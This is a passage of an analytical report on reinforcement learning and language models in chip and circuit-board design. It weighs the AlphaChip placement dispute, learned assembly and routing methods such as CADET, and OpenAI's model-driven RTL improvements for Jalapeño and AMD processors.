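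Google refused to let the group publish. Goldie and colleagues report that an internal committee decided the group's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing, and they still don't know how the group got its numbers. Nobody outside Google can rerun either side's tests on the TPU blocks. Outsiders can rerun the tests on the older public circuits, but those circuits are the least like a TPU.

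The next challenge came in 2023 with *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by a group at the University of California, San Diego. The group rebuilt the parts missing from Google's released code and trained the system on three openly available processor designs. A commercial placer from the software company Cadence produced the best layouts, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip. A designer from IBM also beat AlphaChip.

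Markov then combined both studies into a broader critique, first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, without running new experiments. He cited two other results as evidence. No reinforcement learning method finished in the top five of an open research contest in 2023, and a 2024 comparison of seven placement methods on 20 circuits found that the learned ones did worse than RePlAce and related methods. Neither result is about AlphaChip itself. Markov also accused Mirhoseini and colleagues of cherry-picking and misreporting, which Goldie and colleagues deny.

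A Google researcher who had worked on "Stronger Baselines" went further and alleged fraud. Google fired the researcher in 2022, and the researcher then sued for wrongful termination. Goldie and colleagues cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator said the researcher suspected fraud but admitted having no evidence of it.

*Nature*, which had published the 2021 paper, added a warning to it in September 2023 and began a second review. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the original authors. Goldie and colleagues quote the editor as concluding that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum's one new TPU result, on another secret block, resolved none of the main concerns. The review is a reason to doubt the accusations of misconduct. It is weaker evidence on whether AlphaChip beats good alternatives,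 and there are now better experiments on that question.

### A rerun with Google's trained model

Goldie and colleagues argued that the San Diego group had tested a weakened version of AlphaChip, with no pre-training and too little computing power. They also objected that some training runs stopped too early and that the test circuits used old manufacturing processes. The group redid its experiments with these objections in mind. The current version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which a journal accepted in December 2025, starts from the AlphaChip model that Google released in 2024, already pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

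They tested the learned method on three designs: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool (324). They laid out each design in three manufacturing processes, called 45, 12 and 7 nanometres (nm), where smaller numbers mean newer technology. They compared the method with RePlAce, Cadence's placer, human experts at IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego, and a stronger version of annealing. The annealing program ran 80 searches in parallel and, nine times during the run, replaced them all with copies of the best eight. Cadence's software then completed every layout, including all the wiring, and measured the result.

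In the table, AlphaChip's result is always 100, so a figure below 100 means that the rival did better.

| Test case | Wire: annealing | Wire: Cadence | Wire: people | Total slack: annealing | Total slack: Cadence | Total slack: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 80 | 81 | 94 | 224 | 376 | 90 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 87 | 70 | 78 | 203 | 24 | 22 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 102 | 91 | 96 | 18 | 3 | 37 |
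| Ariane, 12 nm | 89 | 84 | 104 | 88 | 71 | 53 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 87 | 66 | 71 | 107 | 325 | 36 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 102 | 86 | 93 | 73 | 95 | 86 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 87 | 83 | 116 | 134 | 139 | 78 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 82 | 69 | 73 | 29 | 17 | 25 |
| MemPool, 7 nm | 99 | 85 | 90 | 150 | 36 | 31 |

The human experts had less total negative slack than AlphaChip in all nine cases and shorter wires in seven. On the two larger designs, they also did better on power and worst negative slack every time. Each expert layout took less than 12 hours. Cadence's placer had shorter wires in all nine cases and less total negative slack in six.

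Annealing did less well. It used less wire than AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip had better total slack in more than half. This 1980s method therefore beats AlphaChip on wirelength and usually on the proxy cost, but it is doubtful that it does so on timing.

AlphaChip also beat the human experts in all nine cases on proxy cost, the score Google trained it to improve, but its timing was worse than theirs every time. When Cheng and colleagues compared the proxy costs of 30 AlphaChip layouts in the 7 nm process with the final results, the rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 for total negative slack.

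A single timing figure is weak evidence, however, because results vary between training runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7 nm, the worst negative slack ranged from 97 to 198 picoseconds. AlphaChip's lead over Google's engineers in 2021 was between 6 and 52 picoseconds per block. The 2021 runs used different circuits and pre-training, so the noise may have been smaller, but one layout per block is still too few to establish a lead of that size. The same caution applies to individual figures in the table above, though noise alone is unlikely to produce nine human wins in a row.

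AlphaChip also cost much more to run. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, it ran for 64 hours on hardware that rents for about $33 an hour, for a total of roughly $2,100. Annealing took 11 hours and cost about $36, and Cadence's placer took 20 minutes. A company designing its own processors can easily afford $2,100 per block, but the days of waiting matter more if it wants to try many versions of a chip.

The group also tested a 7 nm version of Ariane that Google had published. The group's trained AlphaChip layouts had a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's own result of 0.787, so the group was probably not running the code badly. Annealing reached 0.750 and used 14% less wire.

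Cheng and colleagues then joined four copies of that circuit to make one with 532 macros. They chose this size because the addendum in *Nature* had mentioned production blocks with more than 500. AlphaChip took 189 hours on it, while annealing took 10 hours and produced a layout that used 12% less wire.

Training sometimes failed. When the group started from an untrained network, it got no usable result for MemPool at 7 nm or for the four-copy circuit, even after repeated attempts. Google's pre-trained model produced layouts for both. Two runs on the same machine, with the same netlist and random seed, could end differently, with one learning normally and the other never improving.

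### Which of Google's objections remain

The objection about pre-training was a good one, because the 2023 study understated what AlphaChip could do on larger circuits. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, the pre-trained model's layout used 31% less wire than the layout from a network trained from scratch. On a circuit made of two copies of Google's Ariane, it used 36% less. On the ordinary Ariane designs, pre-training didn't help noticeably, and training from scratch took about as long to reach a good layout, although Google had reported a large difference in speed on its own version.

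Pre-training closed only part of the gap, and the rerun doesn't show whether better training data would close the rest. Google's model was pre-trained on TPU blocks, while the San Diego test cases were general-purpose processors. Google normally pre-trains AlphaChip on earlier TPU blocks and then uses it on new ones, which should suit it better.

The San Diego group tried something similar by pre-training on altered versions of the test circuits. On Ariane, this worked worse than Google's model. For MemPool at 45 nm, pre-training converged with three or four variants but not with five or seven. At 12 nm, all five attempts failed. Each run lasted only 50 rounds of training, so these results may be better evidence about the published method than about pre-training in general.

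The rerun addresses most of the objection about computing power. The 2023 study used 26 parallel programs to generate practice layouts and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), while Google used 512 programs and 16 GPUs. For the rerun, Cheng and colleagues increased the number of programs to 256 but kept 8 GPUs, because a later paper by Google researchers recommended an eight-GPU setup for good results. They also trained for longer to make up for the slower hardware.

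The researchers doubled training from 200 rounds to 400 to address the complaint about unfinished runs, and they repeated failed runs before giving up on them. This rules out the simple explanation that AlphaChip needed more time. Nobody has explained why identical runs diverge, and Google's internal setup may not have the problem.

Whether the test circuits are too old for a fair comparison is only partly settled. The 7 nm process in the main comparison is an academic model that no factory uses to make chips. Google's published Ariane does come from a real 7 nm process, but the file lacks the information needed to measure timing, so the group could compare only wirelength and proxy cost. Goldie and colleagues, who work only with 7 nm and newer processes, note that wiring congestion sets in at lower densities on processes below 10 nm. That might change how the methods rank, so the 45 and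 12 nm results are weaker evidence of how they would rank on Google's blocks.

Goldie and colleagues also objected to the comparison with Cadence's placer, because it is closed-source and Cadence could have borrowed from AlphaChip after 2020. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested three versions of the placer on Ariane at 7 nm. The oldest, from 2019, used 13% less wire than AlphaChip, so at least on this circuit the commercial tool was ahead before Google published its method. This result is hard to reconcile with Google's blind test, in which AlphaChip easily beat both commercial tools. The difference may come from the kind of block and how much relevant training AlphaChip had, but testing that would require TPU blocks.

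The evidence now largely supports Google in one dispute. Markov had emphasized that Google fed a rough placement from commercial software into its clustering step, and in the 2023 study this placement improved some results by 7–10%. In the rerun, AlphaChip did about as well without it. Google had found the same on a TPU block.

The results from Cheng and colleagues may also underrate the version of AlphaChip that Google's engineers use today. They left out DREAMPlace, which Google now recommends for the standard cells, from their main comparison because they wanted to test the original method. That was a reasonable choice for judging the 2021 paper.

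### Interests and secret data

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean created the system they defend, and Google sells access to TPUs through its cloud business. Kahng, the senior author of the San Diego studies, led the work on RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip was claimed to beat. According to Markov, Kahng also reviewed the *Nature* paper and had supervised Markov's doctorate in the 1990s. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov had worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design tools.

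They also note that Markov's critique did not disclose that he co-authored "Stronger Baselines". This is a real flaw, because the critique presented that manuscript and the San Diego study as the work of separate groups confirming each other. Agreement between groups with such close ties is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

The data matter more than the relationships, and the San Diego group is now in a better position on data. Goldie and colleagues complained that the group had ignored more than ten requests for the netlists behind its 2023 results. For the rerun, the group published its test circuits, scripts and results, except for details of the 12 nm process that the manufacturer keeps confidential. Outside researchers have since replicated the group's annealing results.

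Google has released AlphaChip's training code and one trained model, though two components of the software are available only in compiled form. The TPU blocks, the model's training data and the rankings from the blind test remain private. A second team at Google reproduced the 2021 results before the code came out. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by anyone else.

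### Expert-level placement in 2026

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) write in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* that newer learning systems also often fall short of expert layouts, and they blame the reward. Experts keep macros in regular patterns, avoid awkward gaps and leave room for power lines, and no one has found a good formula that captures all of this.

The researchers, from Nanjing University and Huawei, had the system learn its reward from finished expert layouts instead. They collected 50 layouts of two circuits, Ariane and a large public test circuit called superblue1, and treated each layout as if the expert had placed the macros one at a time. One version learned to give a higher reward to the expert's position for each macro than to a random legal one. The other used a related method that infers a reward from the whole sequence of placements.

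One test of how closely a reward matched expert judgement was how often it scored the expert's choice above all the random alternatives. On superblue1, MaskPlace's wirelength reward did so 12% of the time, compared with 4% expected by chance. The two learned rewards did so 78% and 100% of the time, but they had been trained on this circuit.

Better rewards produced better layouts. On superblue1, the version that learned from whole sequences cut total negative slack by 45% compared with MaskPlace and used 13% less wire. It still had a third more total negative slack than the expert layout and used 12% more wire. The other version beat the expert layout on worst negative slack but not on total negative slack.

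Record-low wirelength is a poor basis for calling a layout superhuman. On Ariane, MaskPlace used 6% less wire than the expert, but its total negative slack was 36% worse.

Chen and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of experts. That is fair for congestion and some timing figures, but generous for the rest. They compared their systems with experts only on the two circuits that supplied the training layouts. On 12 unfamiliar circuits, they compared their systems with other programs, and the sequence-based version had the best average rank on most measures. They did not test AlphaChip, so the study does not show how AlphaChip would do against the same experts.

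### How far the claim holds

It is reasonable to believe that AlphaChip's layouts for TPU blocks have shorter wires than those of Google's own engineers and are good enough to manufacture. The blind test suggests that their overall quality was also competitive in 2020, but the only evidence for this result is Google's own account. The published figures for power and timing cover five blocks and are mixed.

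For processors other than Google's TPUs, the best public evidence is against the claim that the learned method beats human designers and older algorithms. In every San Diego test, human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip model on timing, and a commercial placer beat it on wirelength in far less time. AlphaChip did outscore the experts on its own proxy cost. A fair trial on Google's chips would compare AlphaChip with a strong annealing program and a current commercial tool on a few recent TPU blocks, which only Google can provide. It would run each method several times and measure power and timing after the final wiring.

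## Assembly machines and circuit-board routing

A factory must mount a finished chip on a printed circuit board (PCB) before it can be used. The board is a flat panel whose copper wires connect the chip to memory, power and the rest of the computer. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to both designing and assembling these boards, which are easy to confuse because they use the same terms. In design, placement means choosing where the components will go, and routing means drawing the wires between them. When a factory assembles the board, placement means setting the components on it, and a route is the path of the machine head that does this.

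Once engineers have designed a board, the assembly machine repeats the same route for every copy, so saving one second per board saves about 28 hours of machine time over 100,000 boards.

### The path of a pick-and-place machine

A pick-and-place machine takes parts from feeders, each supplying one type. Its head has several nozzles, each of which holds one part by suction. The head collects a batch of parts, moves over the board, sets them down and goes back for more. The planning software must choose which type of part each feeder supplies, which parts the head carries on each trip and in what order it sets them down.

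Suppose all the parts come from a feeder at (0,0) and the head can carry two at a time. The four parts belong at A (10,0), B (10,1), C (0,10) and D (1,10). If A and B share a trip, the head travels 10 units to A, 1 to B and about 10.05 back, or 21.05 in total. The trip for C and D is just as long, so the whole job takes about 42 units. If A shares a trip with C, and B with D, the head crosses the board on each trip. Those trips are 34.14 and 32.83 units long, or about 67 in total.

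The better route saves a smaller share of the time than of the distance. *A hierarchical decoupling framework and hybrid adaptive genetic algorithm* (Kou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine whose head moves at 800 millimetres per second and takes 0.12 seconds to pick up a part and another 0.12 to place it. If the units in the example are centimetres, the better route, which is 37% shorter, takes about 1.5 seconds instead of 1.8, or 17% less time, leaving out vertical movements.

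Finding the best order of stops within a trip is a travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. *A survey of surface mount device placement machine optimisation* (Ayob and Kendall, 2008) found that researchers generally model pick-and-place sequencing this way. Once the planner also has to decide which parts travel together, the task looks more like vehicle routing, where vans with limited space make deliveries from a depot. The head acts as the van and the feeders as the depot, but the planner also chooses where in the depot to keep each item.

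No known method finds the best answer to every large problem of either kind in a reasonable time. An assembly machine that carries six parts at a time has about 240 million possible plans for placing just 12 parts, and many boards have hundreds.

Real machines add more conditions. Each nozzle fits only some parts, and in the factory that Kou and colleagues studied, changing a nozzle takes 1.5 seconds, longer than picking and placing six small parts. Small parts usually go on before large ones, because the fast movements used for small parts can shake large ones out of position. If neighbouring feeders hold the right parts, the head can pick up several at once.

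Most factories also put several machines in a row, and the slowest one limits how fast the line can run. For one board with 237 parts, Kou and colleagues gave 102 parts to the fastest machine, 97 to the next and 38 to the third, which handled large parts and had three nozzles. The machines then needed about 82, 81 and 72 seconds.

### How much learning speeds up assembly

*Two-Stage Optimization of PCBA Placement Route Schedule Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from the Harbin Institute of Technology, describes a method for machines with a row of nozzles along a beam. In the first stage, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning assigns the placement points one after another, using the points it has already chosen to predict the next. In the second stage, dynamic programming determines the order in which the nozzles set down their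 parts.

Dynamic programming builds the best order for a whole trip from the best orders for smaller groups of parts. The standard version for route problems keeps only the shortest route for each possible set of visited sites and last stop. With 12 parts, it keeps at most 24,576 routes, compared with 479 million complete orders. This method is practical for the handful of parts in one trip but not for the hundreds on a board, so it makes sense to leave the larger assignment problem to a learned policy.

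The method shortened the head's route by 4.62% on average compared with other published methods. Picking up and placing each part takes the same time however short the route is, so total assembly time would normally fall by a smaller percentage.

Another Harbin-led study, *Joint Optimization of Feeder Allocation and Pickup Scheduling in Pcb Assembly* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trained two cooperating policies, one to arrange the feeders and one to plan the pickups. They learned to minimize pickups within a limit on the number of trips. Their plans were 9.77% better on average than those of mainstream methods and took much less time to compute. The speed may matter more than the better plans to a factory that often switches products, because a trained policy can produce a plan directly, while a search has to start again for each board.

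*FlexSim-Simulated PCB Assembly Line Optimization Using Deep Q-Network* gave the learner much less freedom. In this 2024 study, a network chose among five simple rules at each step, such as taking the component nearest to the head. The learned policy finished each of nine simulated production jobs 0.2% to 1.1% sooner than the best single rule for that job. In one job, assembling 1,000 boards took about 70 hours, and the learned policy saved 33 minutes.

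Methods without learning have achieved gains at least as large. Kou and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of plans, combines the better ones and makes random changes. On a board with 322 parts, their plan took 123 seconds, while plans from two simpler genetic algorithms took 138 and 146. The board data came from a real factory, but the researchers calculated the times from a model that assumed constant arm speeds and no collisions.

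In *Phased Hybrid Algorithm with Adaptive Hyper-NSGA-II for Matrix Placement Machines*, Bi, Lu and colleagues (2026) also used a genetic algorithm and reported improvements of 6% to 38% over published methods on production data. The machines they studied have nozzles in a grid, and methods for single-row machines don't suit them well, so some of the gain may come from a better fit to the machine.

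These percentages don't show whether learning beats search, because the studies used different machines and measured different things. Ayob and Kendall had already complained in 2008 that the lack of standard machines made results hard to compare.

None of the studies used a person as the baseline, which is reasonable because factories had already given this task to software by 2008. It is more useful to compare against the commercial software a factory would otherwise use. Wiklund (2010) made that comparison in *Optimization of the feeder assignment for PCB assembly machines*, in cooperation with Valor, which sold such software. Five methods, none using reinforcement learning, each cut simulated production time by about 1%. Wiklund suspected that the simplified measure they minimised was too imprecise to separate good feeder arrangements from slightly worse ones. AlphaChip's proxy cost is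 similarly poor at separating good layouts.

MakinaRocks, which sells industrial AI, reports that its reinforcement learning system matched an existing algorithm within eight weeks. The company also claims a significant cut in production time, but gives no figure. Matching the existing algorithm that quickly is a respectable result, but it would not shorten production time.

### Drawing the wires on a circuit board

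Components on a circuit board must be placed before the wires are routed, a step equivalent to macro placement on a chip. In *RL_PCB*, Vassallo (2023) trained policies that improve a layout by moving one component at a time. After training on six circuits, the policies produced layouts that used less wire than those from simulated annealing, even after another program had routed the boards. *Component Centric Placement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar system that arranges smaller parts around a main component and is rewarded for short wires and no overlaps.

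The router then has to connect the components' metal contacts, called pads. Wires from different nets must not come too close together, so a wire often must pass to another layer of the board through a plated hole called a via. A single violation of the spacing rules can make the board impossible to manufacture.

Earlier learning systems often drew wires one grid cell at a time. This works on a coarse grid, but real boards need a fine one, where a single wire can take hundreds of moves. *PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems on simple boards with five nets. One failed by the time the grid reached 100 by 100 cells, and the other by 200 by 200.

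The researchers at LG AI Research instead let a policy use the routing commands in KiCad, an open-source program for designing boards. The policy selects a net and a starting point, then picks the next point from a list that KiCad provides and chooses whether to push other wires aside or go around them. KiCad draws the wire, checks the design rules and returns the updated board. A long straight wire takes one action on any grid.

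The policy gets a reward after each action. The software gives the board a score, here written Φ:

Φ = connection score − (violation penalty + a·wire length + b·number of vias)

The weights a and b are set in advance, and the reward is the new score minus the old one. If an action raises the score from −10 to −7, its reward is 3. If the next lowers it to −8, the reward is −1. The rewards add up to the total improvement in score, so the policy cannot increase its total reward by making the routing worse and then fixing it. When Song and colleagues raised the weight on vias, the average number of vias per board fell from 4.06 to 2.27.

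This kind of reward gives the policy much more information than AlphaChip's single final score. On ten medium-sized boards, policies trained with it routed 45% of the boards without errors, compared with 38% for policies that received only a final reward, though ten boards are too few to support a strong conclusion.

The larger problem was a lack of training examples. Companies rarely release their boards, and a finished board does not show the steps an engineer took to make it. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, therefore generated 100,000 artificial boards along with the steps for routing them. Their program adds one pad at a time and keeps it only if a search finds a legal way to connect it, so each completed board comes with a recorded solution. The policy first learns to imitate these solutions, then improves through reinforcement learning.

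The table gives results on real boards with two layers. A clean board has every connection and no rule violations.

| Router | Clean boards, 31–100 pads | Connections made, 31–100 pads | Clean boards, 6–31 pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeRouting (hand-written rules) | 65.6% | 96.8% | 82.1% |
| KiCad Routing Tools (hand-written rules) | 27.7% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (general language model) | 56.0% | 86.0% | 83.8% |
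| Reinforcement learning alone | 38.0% | 92.0% | 80.2% |
| CADET | 67.2% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
| CADET, best of three attempts | 79.8% | 95.9% | 96.3% |

On the larger boards, CADET and FreeRouting are effectively tied, with a gap of about two boards out of 141. CADET took 15.5 seconds per board and FreeRouting took 45.6, so CADET could make three attempts in the time FreeRouting needed for one. Keeping the best of the three gave CADET a clear lead, but it then used 9.1 vias per board compared with 4.1, and extra vias tend to slow signals and raise costs. Imitation alone produced 43.1% clean boards, so the combination worked much better than either kind of training by itself.

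LG AI Research developed CADET and ran the test itself, so the results are not independent evidence for its router. But it has released the data and the code that generates the artificial boards, and FreeRouting is a respectable baseline. The results don't carry over to wiring inside a chip, where the layers and design rules are different.

The result for GPT-6 Astra is more surprising. In the July study, an older language model, GPT-5.4, routed none of ten medium-sized boards cleanly, even with five attempts at each. By November, GPT-6 Astra cleanly routed 56% of the larger set in a single attempt. It took more than eight minutes per board, about 32 times as long as CADET, which has only 6.8 million adjustable numbers. CADET is still the better tool, but GPT-6 Astra achieved its result without any routing training from the researchers.

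### Where engineers still check the work

The original human layouts all passed the check, but only because the researchers had discarded boards whose layouts failed it, so the comparison doesn't measure how often engineers make mistakes. Still, every test board had a valid layout, and CADET failed to produce one on its first attempt for about a third of the larger boards. An engineer would have to find and repair the faulty layouts.

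KiCad's check mainly covers geometry and connections. A board can pass it and still have signals that interfere with each other or a component that overheats, so an engineer has to check for these separately. According to the July study, automatic routers rarely finish complex production boards on their own, and the reliable method is still to have an engineer draw the wires with the software's help and look at the board again after each step.

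Some studies also give reinforcement learning a smaller role than their titles suggest. In *Security-Aware Printed-Circuit-Board Routing Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lai and colleagues report routing every test board, but a conventional search drew the wires, and the learned policy chose where to put the points for electrical testing.

Commercial claims are bolder. In Emerj's *Building Better PCB Layouts with AI-Driven Optimization*, the head of product at InstaDeep, which applies reinforcement learning to board layout, described an organisation that had cut a month-long process to a couple of days. This is a vendor's account of one customer, so it is weak evidence of how much time other engineers would save.

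### Effect on the supply of AI computers

Pick-and-place machines assemble the circuit boards for AI processors, power supplies and network equipment. Ayob and Kendall call the placement machine the bottleneck of an assembly line, and Kou and colleagues estimate that placement accounts for 65–70% of the line's processing time. But placement speed may not be what limits the number of AI computers.

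At 123 seconds per board, the line that Kou and colleagues modelled could make about 256,000 boards a year if it never stopped. If a board for AI processors had ten times as many parts and took ten times as long, one line could still make more than 25,000 a year. The improved plan would save about two and a half minutes on each of these boards over the better of the two older algorithms, while the chips on them would have taken months to manufacture.

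A company that needed more capacity could also buy another assembly line. In 2008, placement machines cost between $300,000 and $1 million each, far less than a chip factory. Better planning lets a manufacturer buy fewer machines, but it doesn't increase the output of AI computers if the assembly plant is waiting for chips.

Automatic wiring could also help by shortening the design of a new board. This would bring a new AI computer forward only if the board was delaying it, and engineers can often lay out the board while the factory is still making the chips. The tested routers are also far from ready for this work. CADET's test covered boards with at most two layers and 100 pads, while boards for AI servers are much larger and denser. The PCBWorld collection includes 292 harder boards, with up to 2,103 pads and eight layers, which Song and colleagues set aside for future research.

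Better AI computers would do little to improve CADET or AlphaChip. They could help GPT-6 Astra more, because the computation used to make a general model stronger can also make it better at routing boards. But speeding up this stage of production would add few AI computers.

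## Language models that redesign circuits

General language models also change the circuits inside chips, at an earlier stage of design than AlphaChip. AlphaChip works from a finished netlist, so it cannot replace a wasteful multiplier with a better one. A language model can make that change by rewriting the RTL, the code engineers use to describe circuits.

The most important cases come from OpenAI, which used its GPT models on its own chip, Jalapeño, and then on processors from AMD, one of the largest chip designers.

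### How a model improves a circuit

The work goes round in a loop:

1. Engineers give the model the RTL for one block and a goal, such as less area at the same speed.
2. The model proposes a change and rewrites the code.
3. A checking tool compares the behaviour of the new circuit with that of the old one. If they differ, the model has to fix the change or drop it.
4. Synthesis software translates the new code into gates and estimates its PPA.
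5. The model reads the results and uses them to choose its next change.

According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's work, the models use commercial Synopsys tools for the checking and the PPA estimates.

Suppose a circuit computes a×b + a×c, where a, b and c are 8-bit whole numbers, from 0 to 255. It needs two multipliers and an adder. A simple 8-bit multiplier has about 8 × 8 = 64 small cells, and an adder for the two 16-bit products has 16, for a total of 144. But a×(b + c) gives the same answer with one small adder and one multiplier. The sum b + c can be as large as 510, which takes 9 bits, so the multiplier needs 8 × 9 = 72 cells. The adder needs 8 more, for a total of 80, which is 44% fewer.

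If the model omits the ninth bit of the sum b + c, the circuit shrinks further, to 72 cells, but gives wrong answers. With a = 2, b = 200 and c = 100, the result should be 2 × 300 = 600. An 8-bit sum cannot hold 300, so the adder outputs 300 − 256 = 44, and the circuit outputs 88.

Synthesis software can often make a change this simple by itself. But it normally has to preserve the timing in the RTL tick for tick, so it won't deliver a result one tick earlier. A language model can propose delivering the result earlier and adjust the surrounding code to match.

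### Why the check has to be cheap and reliable

Most proposals fail, so the time it takes to reject them matters a great deal. Suppose one in 50 is an improvement. If an engineer needs an hour to examine each proposal, finding an improvement takes an average of 50 hours of skilled work. If software can check each proposal in five minutes, it takes about four hours of computer time, which can be split across several computers.

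Testing every input is possible only for small circuits. The example has about 17 million combinations of a, b and c, which a computer can test quickly. With 32-bit numbers there are about 8 × 10^28, which would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion tests per second. Random tests would soon catch the missing ninth bit, since it gives the wrong result for about half of all inputs, but they would almost certainly miss an error that appears for only one pair of values.

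Equivalence checkers therefore use logic. The tool feeds the same inputs to both circuits and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their answers differ. It then searches for an input that produces a 1. If it can prove that none exists, the two circuits agree on every input. (Multipliers are notoriously difficult for this kind of proof, and engineers often have to break the problem into parts. If the new circuit answers a tick earlier, the tool also has to know which outputs to compare.)

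If the check is unreliable, a search for the smallest circuit will favour whatever faulty circuits get past it, because leaving something out usually makes a circuit smaller. In the example, the broken circuit is 10% smaller than the correct one. AlphaChip's training had a similar weakness, because its policy learned to improve the proxy cost whether or not the chip improved. But a poor layout still computes the right answers, and engineers can discard it and try another. A faulty multiplier in a manufactured chip may mean making the chip again.

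Proving that two circuits behave alike also doesn't show that the new one is better. The model relies on synthesis to estimate PPA before place-and-route. These estimates are closer to the finished product than AlphaChip's wirelength score because they are based on actual gates with known sizes and delays, but they can still be wrong if the gates turn out to need long wires.

### Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits

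OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom for inference, which means running models after they have been trained. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes its models' changes to the chip's compute blocks as "expert-level design improvements".

The changes concern vector units, which apply the same operation to a whole list of numbers at once, and matrix units, which do the large multiplications that take up most of a language model's computation. Both consist largely of small arithmetic circuits repeated many times, so a saving in one adder applies to every copy of it.

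凤凰网 reports that the models altered the vector unit's floating-point adders and multipliers, its number-format conversion logic, and its pipelines. A floating-point number has a fraction and an exponent, as in 1.5 × 2^3 = 12. To add 1.25 × 2^1 = 2.5 to it, the circuit first rewrites the smaller number as 0.3125 × 2^3, then adds the fractions to get 1.8125 × 2^3 = 14.5, and finally rounds the result if it has too many digits. A pipeline spreads such steps over several clock cycles and keeps the intermediate results in registers. Registers take up silicon, so dividing the steps in a way that leaves less to store saves space on the chip.

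One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area after synthesis and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles. The multiplier is the more impressive result because all of its work now has to fit into a single cycle. The change could have done more harm than good if it had forced the whole chip to run at a slower clock speed. That does not seem to have happened, since OpenAI (2026) reported in June that sample chips were running in its laboratory at the intended production frequency and power.

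In the matrix unit, the models redesigned floating-point circuits and the circuits for low-precision dot products. A dot product multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, so (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) give 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. Low-precision numbers have only a few bits each. Language models usually still work well with them, and the arithmetic needs much less hardware.

OpenAI estimates that the changes together cut standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and about 10% in the matrix unit. If area were the only limit, the same space would hold 15% more vector logic or 11% more matrix logic. The saving for the whole chip is smaller, because a chip also contains memory, networking circuits and much else that the models did not shrink. If the logic of these two units filled 30% of Jalapeño, for example, the changes would free between 3% and 4% of its area.

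According to 凤凰网, tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the redesigned circuits work in silicon, which matters most when a language model has rewritten them. They can't measure the 13% and 10%, because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits for comparison. Those figures remain estimates from the design software, but synthesis software is fairly good at adding up the area of gates, so there is no particular reason to doubt them.

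It's harder to say what the engineers would have achieved without AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the method in a podcast: "You take components that humans have already optimized and just pour compute into it". Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that he also said human designers would have needed weeks to find the same optimisations. A team with many components and a deadline may not be able to spend weeks of expert work on one of them. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) similarly credits AI with helping the team fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule. On this evidence, the models found savings that good engineers could have found but probably would not have had time for.

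### Who did the rest of the chip

OpenAI's chip team had fewer than 100 people. It did what Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) calls the core design. Broadcom did the physical design, from the gates onward, which includes place-and-route, the stage where AlphaChip works. Broadcom also supplied networking technology, and Celestica contributed its experience with circuit boards and racks.

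In June, OpenAI said its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". In August, it added that AI had helped engineers explore different implementations and had shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. If true, this matters more than the area figures, because verification often determines when a chip is ready. But OpenAI gave no measurement of the time saved at any of these stages.

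Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, but AI does not deserve all the credit for that speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm that tested the chip with OpenAI's engineers, accepts that AI is accelerating chip design, but also points to OpenAI's heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and strong team. An experienced partner for the physical design must have helped as well. No similar team built the same chip without AI, so nobody can tell from this one project how much each factor contributed.

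### The work with AMD

A company's first chip is relatively easy to improve because a new team has had little time to refine its circuits. OpenAI's work with AMD, also published in November, is the better test of whether language models can improve mature designs, because AMD has been designing processors for decades.

The models rewrote the RTL of selected blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. 凤凰网 reports that the changes improved PPA by up to 14%. AMD put some of them into a chip design it recently sent for manufacture and added others to its production design files for later versions. It also validated changes to important blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor, where the PPA gains were below 10%.

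Ferreira's (2026) headline, *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, overstates the gain by applying the figure to the whole GPU. Fourteen per cent was the largest gain on any of the selected blocks, not their average gain or the effect on the whole GPU. If the blocks that improved had used 20% of the GPU's power, and each now used 12% less, the GPU would use 2.4% less power.

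It is also unclear what improved by 14%. PPA covers three separate quantities, and engineers can combine them in different ways. One possible score divides performance by power times area. On that score, each of these changes counts as an improvement of about 14%:

| Performance | Power | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 14% higher | unchanged | unchanged |
| unchanged | 12.3% lower | unchanged |
| unchanged | unchanged | 12.3% lower |
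| 4.5% higher | 4.3% lower | 4.3% lower |

These results would mean very different things to a data centre operator. One who is short of electricity would gain a lot from the result in the second row. The result in the third row would make the chip cheaper to manufacture but wouldn't reduce the electricity bill. AMD and OpenAI may also have used a different score, or quoted the best of the three measures.

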